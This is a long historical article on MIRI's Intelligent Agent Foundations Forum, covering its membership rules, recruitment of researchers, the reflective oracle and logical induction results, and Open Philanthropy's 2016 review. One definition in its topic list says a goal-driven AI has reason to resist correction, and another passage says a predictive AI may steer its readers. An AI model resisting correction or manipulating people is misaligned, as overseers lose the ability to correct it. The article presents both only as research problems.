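# The Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum: its influence, and the criticism of its research program

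## The forum, its rules and the researchers it drew in

The Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum was a website for mathematical research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, built the site and opened it to the public in March 2015. Its users were MIRI's own researchers, collaborators who worked elsewhere, and the few newcomers whom the members approved. In October 2018, the AI Alignment Forum, a site by the team behind the group blog LessWrong, replaced it and imported its posts.

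MIRI's researchers used the forum to develop ideas that later became papers, including logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. MIRI's research program also drew criticism, chiefly in a 2016 review by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Most of the criticism was about the research rather than the forum as a place to publish and talk.

### What MIRI was trying to do

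MIRI wanted to find design principles that would still hold for a machine more capable than its developers and able to rewrite itself or build successors. It called this work agent foundations, meaning mathematical and conceptual research on how an ideal agent should reason, decide and trust itself. The field barely existed in early 2014, when MIRI had a list of open problems and one full-time technical researcher. MIRI spent most of its research effort that year attracting more people.

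The forum took its subject matter from MIRI's technical agenda. Patrick LaVictoire (2015), in *Welcome, new contributors!*, the post that opened the site to outsiders, described six problem areas:

- Decision theory, as MIRI studied it, deals with choices in which other parts of the world, such as rival agents, act on predictions of what the agent will do.
- Logical uncertainty is the position of a reasoner who already has the facts that settle a question but cannot afford the computation, as with a very distant digit of pi.
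- Reflective world-models are models of a world that contains the agent itself, including the hardware that its own actions might damage.
- Corrigibility is a willingness to accept correction, which a goal-driven system has reason to resist because a corrected system would stop pursuing its present goal.
- Vingean reflection is reasoning about a more capable successor, and simple logical agents get stuck on it because a consistent formal system cannot prove its own consistency.
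- Value learning is the attempt to have a machine work out what people value, since nobody has managed to write human values down.

### Membership and moderation

Many of the forum's first users had belonged to a closed email group on decision theory or had written about these topics on LessWrong. The site opened by invitation in late 2014, before it had a name. In *Welcome!* (2014), Benja Fallenstein, who worked at MIRI, thanked Vladimir Slepnev, a contributor to the decision theory work, for the initial impetus. Fallenstein wanted a separate site partly because this kind of research had never been fully on topic at LessWrong. MIRI also had results it had not yet written up, and it could do so faster for specialist readers, who would not need the motivation and context that made stand-alone reports slow to write. At the public launch, MIRI's staff told LessWrong readers more bluntly that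 academics they had sent to the blog were puzzled that it mixed decision theory with polyamory, cryonics and Harry Potter.

Anyone could read the site from the beginning, but only invited members could write on it. When MIRI announced the public launch, it highlighted eight posts by six authors from the private months. Three of these authors (Fallenstein, Nate Soares and LaVictoire) were on MIRI's staff, and they had written five of the posts.

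The forum opened only partially in March 2015. Its administrators had taken advice from the founders of MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for research mathematicians, and borrowed its system of letting users earn privileges in steps. Newcomers signed in with a Facebook account and could submit links to material published elsewhere. At first, only members could see a link. Once one member had liked it, other members could reply, and after two likes it became visible to everyone. Newcomers' comments went through the same filter. People who submitted a few good pieces of their own writing were invited to become full members, who could post, comment and like.

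LaVictoire also ruled general advances in AI and machine learning off topic, along with general mathematical logic, philosophy of mind, futurism, existential risk, effective altruism, human rationality and "non-technical philosophizing", unless an author applied them directly to a problem on the agenda. Moderators reserved the right to close discussions that strayed.

Some LessWrong readers objected at once. The first version of the rule excluded anything that nobody could yet model mathematically. One reader pointed out that this would also exclude first attempts to formalise a vague idea, and MIRI softened the wording. A harsher critic called the site an ivory tower and refused to take part, arguing that theory and engineering usually advance together and that safety work on idealised agents with unlimited computing power would have little bearing on the messy systems engineers would build.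 A MIRI collaborator replied that posts on whether deep learning can learn human values would be welcome, but not posts on how well it scores at standard tasks. The collaborator defended the wider approach on the grounds that the problem is easier with unlimited computing power, so it made sense to solve that version first and scale it down afterwards. MIRI later had the same dispute with its professional reviewers.

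### From newcomer to researcher

MIRI had other ways of finding and training people, most of them in person. The most accessible was MIRIx, which reimbursed mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers for the cost of meetings they organised themselves. A meeting could be a few friends reading papers over snacks, or a research workshop lasting several days. MIRI said it wanted the program to get more people thinking about AI safety and to help it find people to invite to its own workshops and to hire. By early 2015 MIRI counted 14 active groups and about 85 people who had come to at least one meeting. Around 25 researchers had already confirmed their interest in an introductory workshop that summer.

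The next step was a MIRI workshop or the summer fellows program, which MIRI ran with the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. According to MIRI's *2016 summer program recap*, the 2016 program lasted 16 days and had 14 participants, from undergraduates to assistant professors. They spent four days on a retreat about reasoning, two on a course in MIRI's agenda, three on joint research, and others on forecasting practice and individual meetings with staff. By then, the 2015 program had supplied one full-time and two part-time researchers.

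*History of the Development of Logical Induction* is Scott Garrabrant's account of how he came to work for MIRI. In December 2013 he described an idea about logical uncertainty to Abram Demski, whom he knew only as a smart person at his local LessWrong meetup. Demski turned out to be almost the only other person working on the problem, and he had a better proposal. In April 2014 the two started the first MIRIx group, in Los Angeles, and in August they visited MIRI. Garrabrant then challenged the group to find an algorithm that gives the right probabilities to sequences of statements whose truth looks random to any sufficiently fast program. In March 2015 he found one and asked MIRI for a summer job to write it up. MIRI took him on as a contractor instead, so he was already working there around the time the forum first allowed outsiders to contribute.

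He first mentions the forum in his account of his first MIRI workshop, in May 2015, where the organisers had reserved time for writing posts for the site. Posting became a large part of how he stayed motivated. He attended the summer fellows program in July, MIRI announced at the end of August that it was hiring him, and he started full time in December.

MIRI explained its hiring of Garrabrant three times, and the explanations differ. MIRI's *Final fundraiser day announcing our new team* (2015) described him as one of the most impressive summer fellows and praised his steady output of new results on the forum. Two weeks later, its *September 2015 Newsletter* (2015) attributed the hiring to a successful fundraiser and the summer workshops. Its *2015 in review* (2016) traced the job offer directly to the workshops and the fellows program, without mentioning the forum. It is not possible to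 say how much credit the forum deserves. The posts gave MIRI a public record of what Garrabrant could do, but he began posting at a workshop, during hours MIRI had set aside for posting.

Demski, like Garrabrant, was connected with MIRI before the forum existed, and he followed much the same path more slowly. After the 2014 visit he became a research associate, which from 2015 meant a paid collaborator based at another institution. By October 2016 he had agreed to join the staff, and MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) lists him among four new full-time researchers.

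Sam Eisenstat, another of the four, is somewhat better evidence of the site's role in drawing in researchers. At a 2015 workshop, Garrabrant proposed a conjecture about how the lengths of proofs relate to counterfactual reasoning, and he later revised it. Eisenstat, who was not on MIRI's staff, disproved both versions in posts on the forum. When MIRI hired him from Google, it cited his past work on its problems (MIRI 2017). The forum posts helped MIRI assess him, though the question they addressed came from a workshop.

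The forum probably mattered most to people who lived far from Berkeley. Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate in Israel, spent 2015 developing "optimal estimators", an approach to logical uncertainty that draws on complexity theory. At the time of its 2015 review, MIRI could cite no formal publication of this work, but much of it was public on the forum. MIRI also listed Kosoy as a MIRIx organiser, apparently for Tel Aviv. Kosoy was not on MIRI's staff, and later described being funded by MIRI without knowing its internal business. Kosoy continued the research after the forum closed, becoming research lead at CORAL and director of AI research at ALTER. Both organisations support the same work as Kosoy's doctorate at the Technion in Haifa.

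Many contributors never took a job at MIRI. Alex Mennen, who posted on the forum and became the contact for the Los Angeles MIRIx group, does not appear in MIRI's lists of new researchers for 2015, 2016 or 2017. In *2017 in review* (2018), MIRI's leaders acknowledged that hiring for agent foundations had required an "extremely close fit" on research taste. They found it easier to recruit for the newer, more experimental projects they had begun in 2017.

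None of MIRI's annual reviews for 2015, 2016 and 2017 credits the forum alone with finding a researcher. The in-person programs also continued without the forum. In the summer of 2018, while the LessWrong team was preparing the replacement site, MIRI ran a ten-week internship for six people, who worked largely on "tiling agents", agents that can trust successors built like themselves (MIRI 2018). The summer fellows program ran for the fifth time in 2019, and MIRIx lasted until 2024.

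### How far the forum reached

MIRI counted 139 top-level posts on the forum for 2015, the forum's first public year, or between two and three a week. All were by MIRI researchers and collaborators. MIRI's reviews of the next two years give no comparable number, and no figure was found for the forum's total posts or for its contributors in any year.

That is a respectable rate for work this difficult, but it came from a small group, and the admission rules helped keep it small. At the launch, a LessWrong reader in Oxford pointed out that several productive researchers there had no Facebook account, so they could not register. MIRI agreed that a second way to log in was a high priority but said it lacked developer time. Another newcomer found that a link had become public after two likes while their own replies under it stayed hidden, and warned that this would discourage people.

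One of the first commenters on Fallenstein's welcome post predicted that discussion would be sparse even among members, because mathematical proposals take so long to write, read and digest. The commenter urged authors not to lose heart if nobody seemed to be responding. It is hard to say how accurate the prediction was without a count of comments.

The forum's focus on agent foundations was becoming too narrow even for MIRI. According to MIRI's *2016 in review* (2017), three of the six research workshops it held that year outside its summer colloquium dealt with agent foundations, and the other three with a new agenda on machine learning systems, led by Jessica Taylor. Some of this newer work appeared on the forum, but Taylor and LaVictoire both left MIRI in mid-2017. By then MIRI had also begun to keep more of its results private, a policy it dated to early 2017, and it acknowledged that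 less of its new work was reaching the public. The forum relied so heavily on MIRI's staff for posts that this must have affected it, although MIRI did not say how much of the private work would otherwise have been posted there.

In July 2018, the LessWrong team launched a closed test version of the Alignment Forum and explained why it wanted to replace the old site. Parts of the old site's design made it difficult to maintain and made new researchers harder to bring in. The site also focused on agent foundations, which by 2018 was one paradigm among several, and the team wanted researchers from different paradigms to talk to one another.

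### The handover to the Alignment Forum

The new site launched in October 2018. Habryka wrote in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* that MIRI had built and maintained the old forum "for the past two years". The dates on the posts show that it ran for longer, first for a few months in private from late 2014 and then for more than three and a half years in public. When the old forum closed, Habryka's team worked with MIRI to import its posts and forward its web addresses.

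The Alignment Forum kept membership restricted. It opened with between 50 and 100 members, mostly researchers at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and a few academic centres and their collaborators, and its managers expected that number to grow slowly. It also kept support for mathematical notation, though with some early trouble. On the old forum, authors could write an essay in an outside editor and paste in the source text, including formulas. One tester who had relied on this reported that the new site's editor made formulas hard to copy, search or correct.

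The larger change was in how the forum treated outsiders. MIRI had built its forum partly to get away from LessWrong, but every post and comment on the new Alignment Forum also appeared on LessWrong, where anyone with an account could respond. Members could promote good posts and comments from LessWrong to the Alignment Forum, and the two sites kept separate reputation scores so that specialists could see how other specialists rated a contribution. Under Habryka's design, moderators would notice people whose contributions members often promoted and rated highly, and consider them for membership. The old forum had also let members promote outsiders' work, but it hid that work from the public until two members had approved it, while a newcomer's posts on LessWrong were public immediately.

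The launch also came with introductory material, of which the old forum had little beyond a few digests of its own posts. *Embedded Agency*, one of the opening series, by Garrabrant and Demski, restated MIRI's agenda for a general reader. Agent foundations now shared the site with other approaches, and the people invited to test the site seemed content with the mix. In a survey of 34 of them, theoretical alignment research scored 4.4 on average and machine learning research 4.2, on a scale where 5 meant wanting a third of all posts to be of that kind.

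## Which forum results became papers

Reflective oracles, which let idealised agents predict one another without contradiction, are the clearest case of forum posts turning into papers. Fallenstein and others developed the theory on the site over the winter of 2014–15, and two conference papers followed in 2015. The forum played a smaller part in logical induction, where the decisive step came at MIRI's office. Other lines of work, including a theorem that Fallenstein had advertised in the forum's first post, seem not to have become papers.

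### The four promised topics

In *Welcome!*, Fallenstein promised posts on four topics within two weeks. The topic that was developed the furthest was a model of perfect reasoners in a world with other, equally powerful reasoners. Fallenstein planned to use it to repair AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal agent, which cannot represent a world that contains another AIXI. This work became the two papers on reflective oracles.

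Another topic was utility indifference, Stuart Armstrong's proposal for adjusting an AI's goals so that it is indifferent to whether people correct it. MIRI had already formalized the idea and described its problems in its paper on corrigibility, so the forum could only add discussion. Fallenstein also promised a new variant that avoided the known problems but might introduce others, though it is unclear what became of it.

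The promised theorem was about a version of updateless decision theory (UDT) that chooses by searching for proofs. The agent goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst, looking for a proof that some action would lead to each one, and takes the first action for which it finds a proof. A LessWrong contributor had already argued that every decision theory fails on some "fair" problem, meaning one that rewards or punishes an agent only for what it does, not for how it decides. Fallenstein made that argument precise and then proved a positive counterpart. For any provably fair problem, adding certain true axioms to the agent's proof system lets it get the best outcome open to any agent.

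This theorem is weaker than it sounds, because the added axioms state which outcome follows from which action. A follow-up post, *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*, removed much of the weakness by replacing the tailored axioms with a single, sufficiently strong assumption of consistency. Other posts found limits to the theorem, which does not extend even to some simple problems that involve predicting the agent's action. *Third-person counterfactuals* pointed out that the theorem compares the agent with other agents, not with what the same agent would have got by acting differently. In *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT*, an agent that always takes the same action sometimes beats a strengthened version of UDT.

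Fallenstein had proved an earlier version with Nate Soares and Kenny Easwaran during Easwaran's two-day visit to MIRI, before the result was announced and improved on the forum. The follow-up post included a hope of publishing one supporting theorem in a peer-reviewed source, and a note that the theorem was already in the work of logician George Boolos. The main result appears to have been published only as a series of posts.

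The last topic was safe oracles, AI systems that only make predictions. Such a system can make its predictions come true by influencing the people who read them. Fallenstein posted a proposal, illustrated with tennis matches, in which the system considers an imaginary agent on the moon that cannot affect the match. Another contributor suggested, more simply, giving every message a tiny chance of being erased before anyone sees it and rewarding the system for accuracy when that happens. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* later addressed a similar problem by making several predictors compete, which removes their incentive to influence the decision. There is no known connection between that paper and the forum.

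### How reflective oracles work

An ideal Bayesian reasoner may not know which world it lives in, but it is supposed to know what would happen in each world it considers possible. This assumption fails when a world contains a second reasoner trying to predict the first. In the game of matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that can predict each other perfectly. Whatever the first chooses, the second chooses the opposite, and the first would then do better by switching. If they try to predict each other by running each other's code, neither program ever finishes.

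Classical game theory avoids the contradiction by letting players randomise, but it treats players as special objects outside the ordinary world. Fallenstein's *Topological truth predicates* (2014) also used randomness, but made the players an ordinary part of the environment. The post used the language of set theory, and Paul Christiano, then at UC Berkeley, commented that few people could follow it. Christiano had discussed a version for computer scientists with Scott Aaronson in March 2013, and had worked it out with Jessica Taylor that April after a MIRI workshop. The central idea is therefore older than the forum, but it stayed in Christiano's email until a forum post revived it.

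Fallenstein switched to the computational version in the next posts. Programs can query the oracle about other programs, including programs that query the same oracle. A query consists of a program M and a probability p, and it asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. For programs that are certain to halt with a 0 or a 1, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, gave these rules:

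- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, the oracle returns 1.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, the oracle returns 0.
- If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may return either answer at random.

Let M be a program that queries the oracle about itself, with p = 1/2, and outputs the opposite of the answer. Let q be the probability that the oracle returns 1, so that M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were greater than 1/2, M would output 1 less than half the time, so the oracle would have to return 0 and q would be 0, a contradiction. If q were less than 1/2, the same reasoning would make q equal to 1, also a contradiction. So q must be 1/2. M then outputs 1 exactly half the time, the only case in which the oracle may randomise.

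Fallenstein and colleagues proved that an oracle can follow these rules for all such programs at once. Their proof uses a fixed-point theorem of the kind that proves Nash equilibria exist. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

They also showed how an agent could use the oracle to choose between two actions. Let u₀ and u₁ be the expected utilities of actions 0 and 1, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2. This probability is greater than 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better, so the agent queries the oracle about the program with p = 1/2 and takes the action the oracle returns. When several such agents meet, they play a Nash equilibrium, and every Nash equilibrium corresponds to some reflective oracle. In matching pennies, for example, each agent plays heads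 half the time.

The agents can still reach an outcome that is worse for both of them. A reader of the first post asked what they would do in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. Fallenstein confirmed that the agents would betray each other, and added that this was not meant as a recommendation. When a game has several equilibria, the oracle determines which one the agents play.

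### From posts to conference papers

The theory kept changing on the forum. Fallenstein's *Multibit reflective oracles* (2015) extended it to programs that output streams of bits and changed how the oracle treats programs that may never halt. Both changes made the theory easier to combine with Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis and gives simpler ones more weight. A later post showed that the single-bit version could serve the same purpose.

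*Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) presented that application at an artificial general intelligence conference in Berlin in July 2015. A five-page version of the game theory paper appeared in the proceedings of a logic workshop in Taipei that October. None of the longer version's nineteen references is to a forum post, so counting academic citations of the forum would miss its best example of published work. A MIRIx group at Stanford worked through the game theory paper in May 2015 and posted a report to the forum on how other kinds of equilibrium might correspond to oracles.

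### The grain of truth problem

The next paper applied reflective oracles to a known problem in game theory. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players in an infinitely repeated game will end up close to a Nash equilibrium if each player gives some probability, however small, to the strategies the others are really using, and acts optimally on those beliefs. The first condition, called the "grain of truth", is hard to satisfy because the best response to a set of strategies usually lies outside the set.

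*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrated this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which every available strategy cooperates until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. The best response is always another strategy of this type. But if the set also includes tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may fall outside it. Game theorists knew of only small sets that avoided the problem, and had several proofs that no set could have certain combinations of properties.

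Leike and colleagues used the set of all strategies that a program can compute with access to a reflective oracle. This set contains every ordinary computable strategy, as well as the best responses to strategies in the set, because the oracle can handle queries about programs that use it.

They also replaced the earlier existence proof with a construction. An ordinary program lists all possible queries and assigns approximate answers to the first few. It runs the programs involved for a limited number of steps to check that the answers are consistent, then either answers more queries or backtracks. The answers eventually settle on a reflective oracle. Nobody can tell at any given moment how close the answers are to the oracle, so the construction approximates it in principle but is not a practical algorithm.

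Players who do not know what game they are in can still fail to reach an equilibrium. In one example, two players of matching pennies each start out convinced that any departure from a fixed routine will probably end all future reward. The first repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads. The first wins about two thirds of the time, but neither ever experiments, so they never reach an equilibrium. The paper solves this with Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were true. The players then explore enough to approach an equilibrium.

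The paper appeared at the 2016 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. It drew on the forum at least indirectly, since it built on the two 2015 papers and proved a theorem that one of them had stated without proof.

### Later work on reflective oracles

In 2025, Leike and Taylor, two of the 2016 paper's three authors, partly withdrew the claim in its title. With Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, they wrote in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that the 2016 paper had concentrated on unknown games and so "did not fully correctly formulate or prove" a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. The new paper gives a solution for known repeated games and tidies up many of the earlier proofs. Cole Wyeth also commented on *Multibit reflective oracles*, about ten years after Fallenstein posted it, that its fixed-point argument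 needed one more technical condition. The condition holds, so the result is still valid.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), from a team at Google, also uses reflective oracles to study learning among several agents. It calls the oracles a "landmark" construction. The agents in the paper predict their own actions along with the rest of the world, and treat their own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. Two identical copies can therefore cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. Fallenstein's agents would betray each other, because they use a decision theory in which they consider only what their actions cause.

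Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, asked whether an ideal predictor can learn a rule that covers only part of its data. For example, every even bit in a sequence may repeat the bit before it, while the odd bits follow no computable pattern. Earlier researchers had shown that ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn even this rule, though a normalised form succeeds.

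Kusum's proof constructs a hypothesis that follows the rule on the even bits and copies the predictor's probabilities on the odd ones. With a reflective oracle, this hypothesis is among those the predictor considers, so the predictor's total loss exceeds the hypothesis's by at most a fixed amount that depends on the length of the rule's description. Both assign the same probabilities to the odd bits, so this bound applies to the loss on the even bits, and the predictor must learn them. Garrabrant had noticed much the same trick in November 2015, while working on logical induction.

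This work uses the theory more than a decade after the first post, but it comes largely from one group of connected researchers. Hutter is an author of both 2025 papers, and Wyeth was one of Kusum's mentors.

### Logical induction

Standard probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about mathematics. It requires a reasoner to be at least as confident in a statement's logical consequences as in the statement itself. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, this follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, so an ideal Bayesian would have to be certain of the digit without calculating anything.

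By mid-2015 Garrabrant had two partial solutions. One was the March 2015 algorithm for random-looking statements, such as a claim about the first digit of a number far too large to compute. It passed what Garrabrant called the Benford test, after Benford's law, which says that about 30% of the numbers in many large collections begin with a 1. But its probability for any single statement did not obviously settle on a fixed value. The other was Demski's older method, which settled on probabilities that were consistent with one another but did not handle the random-looking statements.

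Garrabrant spent roughly ten months trying to get one algorithm to do both. According to *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, Garrabrant found the answer in February 2016 while walking to work. Both goals were special cases of a single condition: a gambler who sees the probabilities each day, chooses when to bet and starts with limited money should not be able to win an unlimited amount. Garrabrant told everyone at the MIRI office. Taylor pointed out that they could borrow an idea about continuity from reflective oracles, and by the end of the day the two had shown that suitable probabilities exist.

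Continuity matters because without it a gambler can behave like the contradictory program described earlier, buying whenever the price is below 50 cents and selling otherwise. Every price then leaves the gambler a chance of winning. If gamblers must change their bets smoothly as prices change, there are always prices at which their combined bets gain nothing, whatever turns out to be true.

Garrabrant's forum posts come from the earlier stages of the work, and he first shared the decisive idea with colleagues in person. MIRI's researchers then spent six months cleaning up the theory, and for much of that time they were unsure whether to make it public.

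*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains its result in terms of a stock market. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price is the probability the reasoner gives the statement. A slow process proves one theorem after another. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time (the usual standard for a fast algorithm) can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

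If no fast program can predict whether the nth digit of pi is a 7 for very large n, the price of a share that pays $1 when the digit is a 7 has to approach 10 cents. If the price stayed at 50 cents, a trader could keep selling shares, collecting 50 cents for each and paying out $1 about one time in ten. The trader would make an average of 40 cents a share, and the total profit would grow without limit. Similar arguments show that the probabilities become consistent in the limit, and that the reasoner learns many patterns long before it could prove the individual cases.

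The paper includes an algorithm that meets this standard, but it is of no practical use. It wastes computing resources and has no way of deciding which questions are worth thinking about. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. A logical inductor remains one even if its prices on any finite number of days are replaced with nonsense, so the criterion doesn't constrain the probabilities on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues themselves called the account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

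A shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), followed, and researchers still draw on logical induction. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, discusses it alongside FairBot, a program that cooperates only if it can prove its opponent will. FairBot's proof search either succeeds or fails, whereas a logical inductor could gradually become more confident that the opponent will cooperate. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) trains language models against bettors who try to exploit inconsistencies in their probabilities, and lists logical induction as related work. The idea of judging beliefs by whether a limited trader can exploit them has therefore spread, but this doesn't show that anyone has made the original algorithm practical.

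### Other papers from the same period

Four other results may have started on the forum, but the evidence for this varies. It is strongest for Kosoy's result. In another, Andrew Critch adapted Löb's theorem, which limits what a formal system can prove about its own proofs, to programs with limited time to search for proofs. A third is Taylor's quantilizers, which are agents that choose at random from the best few per cent of actions instead of always taking the best one.

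| Result | Work on the forum | Paper | Later use, where known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benford test | Garrabrant posted while writing the paper | Artificial general intelligence conference, 2016 | Logical induction covers it as a special case |
| Kosoy's optimal estimators | Kosoy developed them in posts during 2015 | Preprint with Alexander Appel, 2016 | Kosoy continued the research after the forum closed |
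| Critch's bounded Löb theorem | Unclear | *Journal of Symbolic Logic*, 2019 | Meulemans and colleagues cite it among work on agents that can read each other's code |
| Taylor's quantilizers | Unclear | Workshop at the AAAI conference on AI, 2016 | – |

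## Open Philanthropy's 2016 review and the replies to it

In 2016 MIRI wanted to expand, and Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was considering whether to fund the expansion. MIRI worked outside academia on problems that often belonged to no established field, and few people were clearly qualified to judge the results, so Open Philanthropy organised its own extensive review. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on a research agenda with limited potential, but still gave MIRI $500,000.

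Open Philanthropy did not assess the forum, though MIRI's researchers had developed much of the work under review there.

### How the review worked

The review covered five papers or results that MIRI considered among its best from the previous 18 months:

- *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about software that checks proofs about other proof-checking software.
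- *Optimal Predictors* was Kosoy's unfinished draft on optimal estimators.
- *Inductive Coherence*, by Garrabrant and colleagues, gave a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that respects the logical relations between them.
- *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, by Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, was about learning from patterns when the answers take longer and longer to arrive.
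- Logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up, achieved the aims of both of Garrabrant's papers at once.

At least three of the five papers came out of work posted on the forum. Kosoy developed optimal estimators in posts there, and MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016) traced Garrabrant's two papers to his forum posts. In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, Garrabrant (2015) proposed an early version of the definition behind *Inductive Coherence*, and another post in that series gave a proof, mostly due to Fallenstein, that an algorithm could satisfy it. Logical induction grew out of this work, although its decisive idea came later and elsewhere. It is unclear whether the paper by Fallenstein and Kumar was connected to the forum.

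Open Philanthropy relied on four technical advisors: Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, Christopher Olah of Google Brain and Dario Amodei of OpenAI. Two of them reviewed each of the four written papers. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and one graduate student. None of these outside reviewers saw the work on logical induction, which MIRI had asked to keep confidential. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's program officer for AI risk, reviewed it after an in-person presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. At the end, the staff and advisors met for a day to discuss their findings.

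The selection was not a fair sample of MIRI's output. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff, both to learn what an additional researcher might contribute and to avoid older work in which Christiano might have had a part. MIRI had also proposed *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, but Open Philanthropy did not review it. MIRI said this was because the paper did not meet other criteria. As a result, the review did not cover the forum's work on reflective oracles.

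### Findings and grant

Most reviewers found the progress "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The paper by Fallenstein and Kumar was a clear exception, and its external reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written it. Reviews of Kosoy's draft were very mixed. Open Philanthropy compared the reviewed work as a whole, which was only part of MIRI's output, to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. Its advisors thought a supervised student would get much more done in that time.

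The advisors generally doubted that solving MIRI's problems would be crucial for making AI safe. Some thought solutions would help but be hard to find. The advisors strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Some advisors did see significant value in versions of MIRI's approach, and Open Philanthropy called its overall judgement of the work's relevance "particularly tentative".

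These doubts were the main reason Open Philanthropy decided against a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. It still gave $500,000, partly because it wasn't sure of its assessment. Christiano had thought about these questions for longer than the other advisors and was the most optimistic about MIRI. Open Philanthropy credited MIRI with drawing early attention to the alignment problem and bringing people into the field. It also hoped for better results from MIRI's new machine learning agenda and wanted to compensate MIRI's staff for their time. But it complained that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had put mainstream researchers off the subject.

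### The objections and Soares's replies

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains the reviews of the three finished papers. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, replied point by point in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016).

The algorithm in *Inductive Coherence* gives each statement a probability and improves it in stages. An external reviewer objected that the time it needs to reach stage n grows double-exponentially, like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, a number with more than 300 digits at n = 10. Soares replied that MIRI wanted a general theory of ideal reasoning, not a practical algorithm, and that the existing theories, such as Solomonoff induction, cannot be computed at all. By that standard, he wrote, "doubly exponential" mainly meant "computable", which was progress.

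That is a reasonable defence of a first theoretical step, but it doesn't fully answer a similar complaint about the paper on delayed answers. The paper's reviewer found it close to self-defeating to assume unlimited computing power when the original question was how to reason without enough of it.

Reviewers also objected that the guarantees in *Inductive Coherence* hold only in the limit. Someone who has to act after a short time cannot tell how close the current probability is to its final value. One of Open Philanthropy's advisors added that the system could assign complete certainty to something it had not proved, as long as more computation would eventually correct the mistake. The advisor preferred research on whether a particular system behaves reasonably now, and gave the example of double Q-learning, which corrects a popular learning algorithm's tendency to overestimate how good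 its situation is.

Soares agreed that such research was worthwhile, but expected the machine learning community to do it without MIRI. He thought the real disagreement was about how hard it would be to align a highly capable AI system without a principled understanding of how it reasons. He was also more hopeful than the advisors that basic research could change what kind of advanced AI people build first.

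The most specific criticism was of the proofs in the paper on delayed answers. An external reviewer said the proof of a lemma needed for the main theorem had gaps. For example, it treated a random quantity as if it were fixed. The reviewer suspected the proof could be repaired, but only with considerable effort. Soares conceded the proof was "a bit lax". Taylor wrote clarifications of the disputed steps, and MIRI added them to the paper.

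The same reviewer asked why the authors had not used a simpler standard method, which gives more weight to forecasters that have done well so far. Soares answered that the paper contained an example designed to make that method fail. In the example, outcomes come in larger and larger batches. One coin flip determines every outcome in a batch, but nobody sees the outcomes until the batch is over. After a long run of heads, the standard method gives nearly all the weight to the forecaster that always predicts heads, though the next batch is as likely to be tails.

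Another external reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the paper's main results in a day or two. Soares agreed with almost all of that review. He wrote that neither of Garrabrant's papers was compelling by itself, but that MIRI found it interesting that the obvious methods for achieving their two aims were incompatible. The attempt to reconcile them had led to logical induction. When MIRI (2016) announced the grant, it described the reviews as "generally negative" but said logical induction, a later result, made it more confident than the reviewers that the papers were steps in the right direction.

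Even the best-received paper did not persuade the advisors that the research would make AI safer. For that paper, Fallenstein and Kumar had built a system that can reason about a chain of proof-checking programs, each checking proofs about the next, to any chosen depth. The external reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. One advisor considered it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of but rated it less promising than usual as safety research. This advisor expected advanced AI to rely mainly on rules of thumb, not proofs. Soares replied that if those rules approximate a method of reasoning that doesn't work, they probably won't work well either.

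### What Soares had predicted

Before the reviews, Soares had estimated the chance that external reviewers would consider each paper good.

| Paper | Soares's estimate | External reception |
|---|---|---|
| Grain of truth | 40% or more | Not reviewed |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 25% | Very mixed, counting the advisors' reviews |
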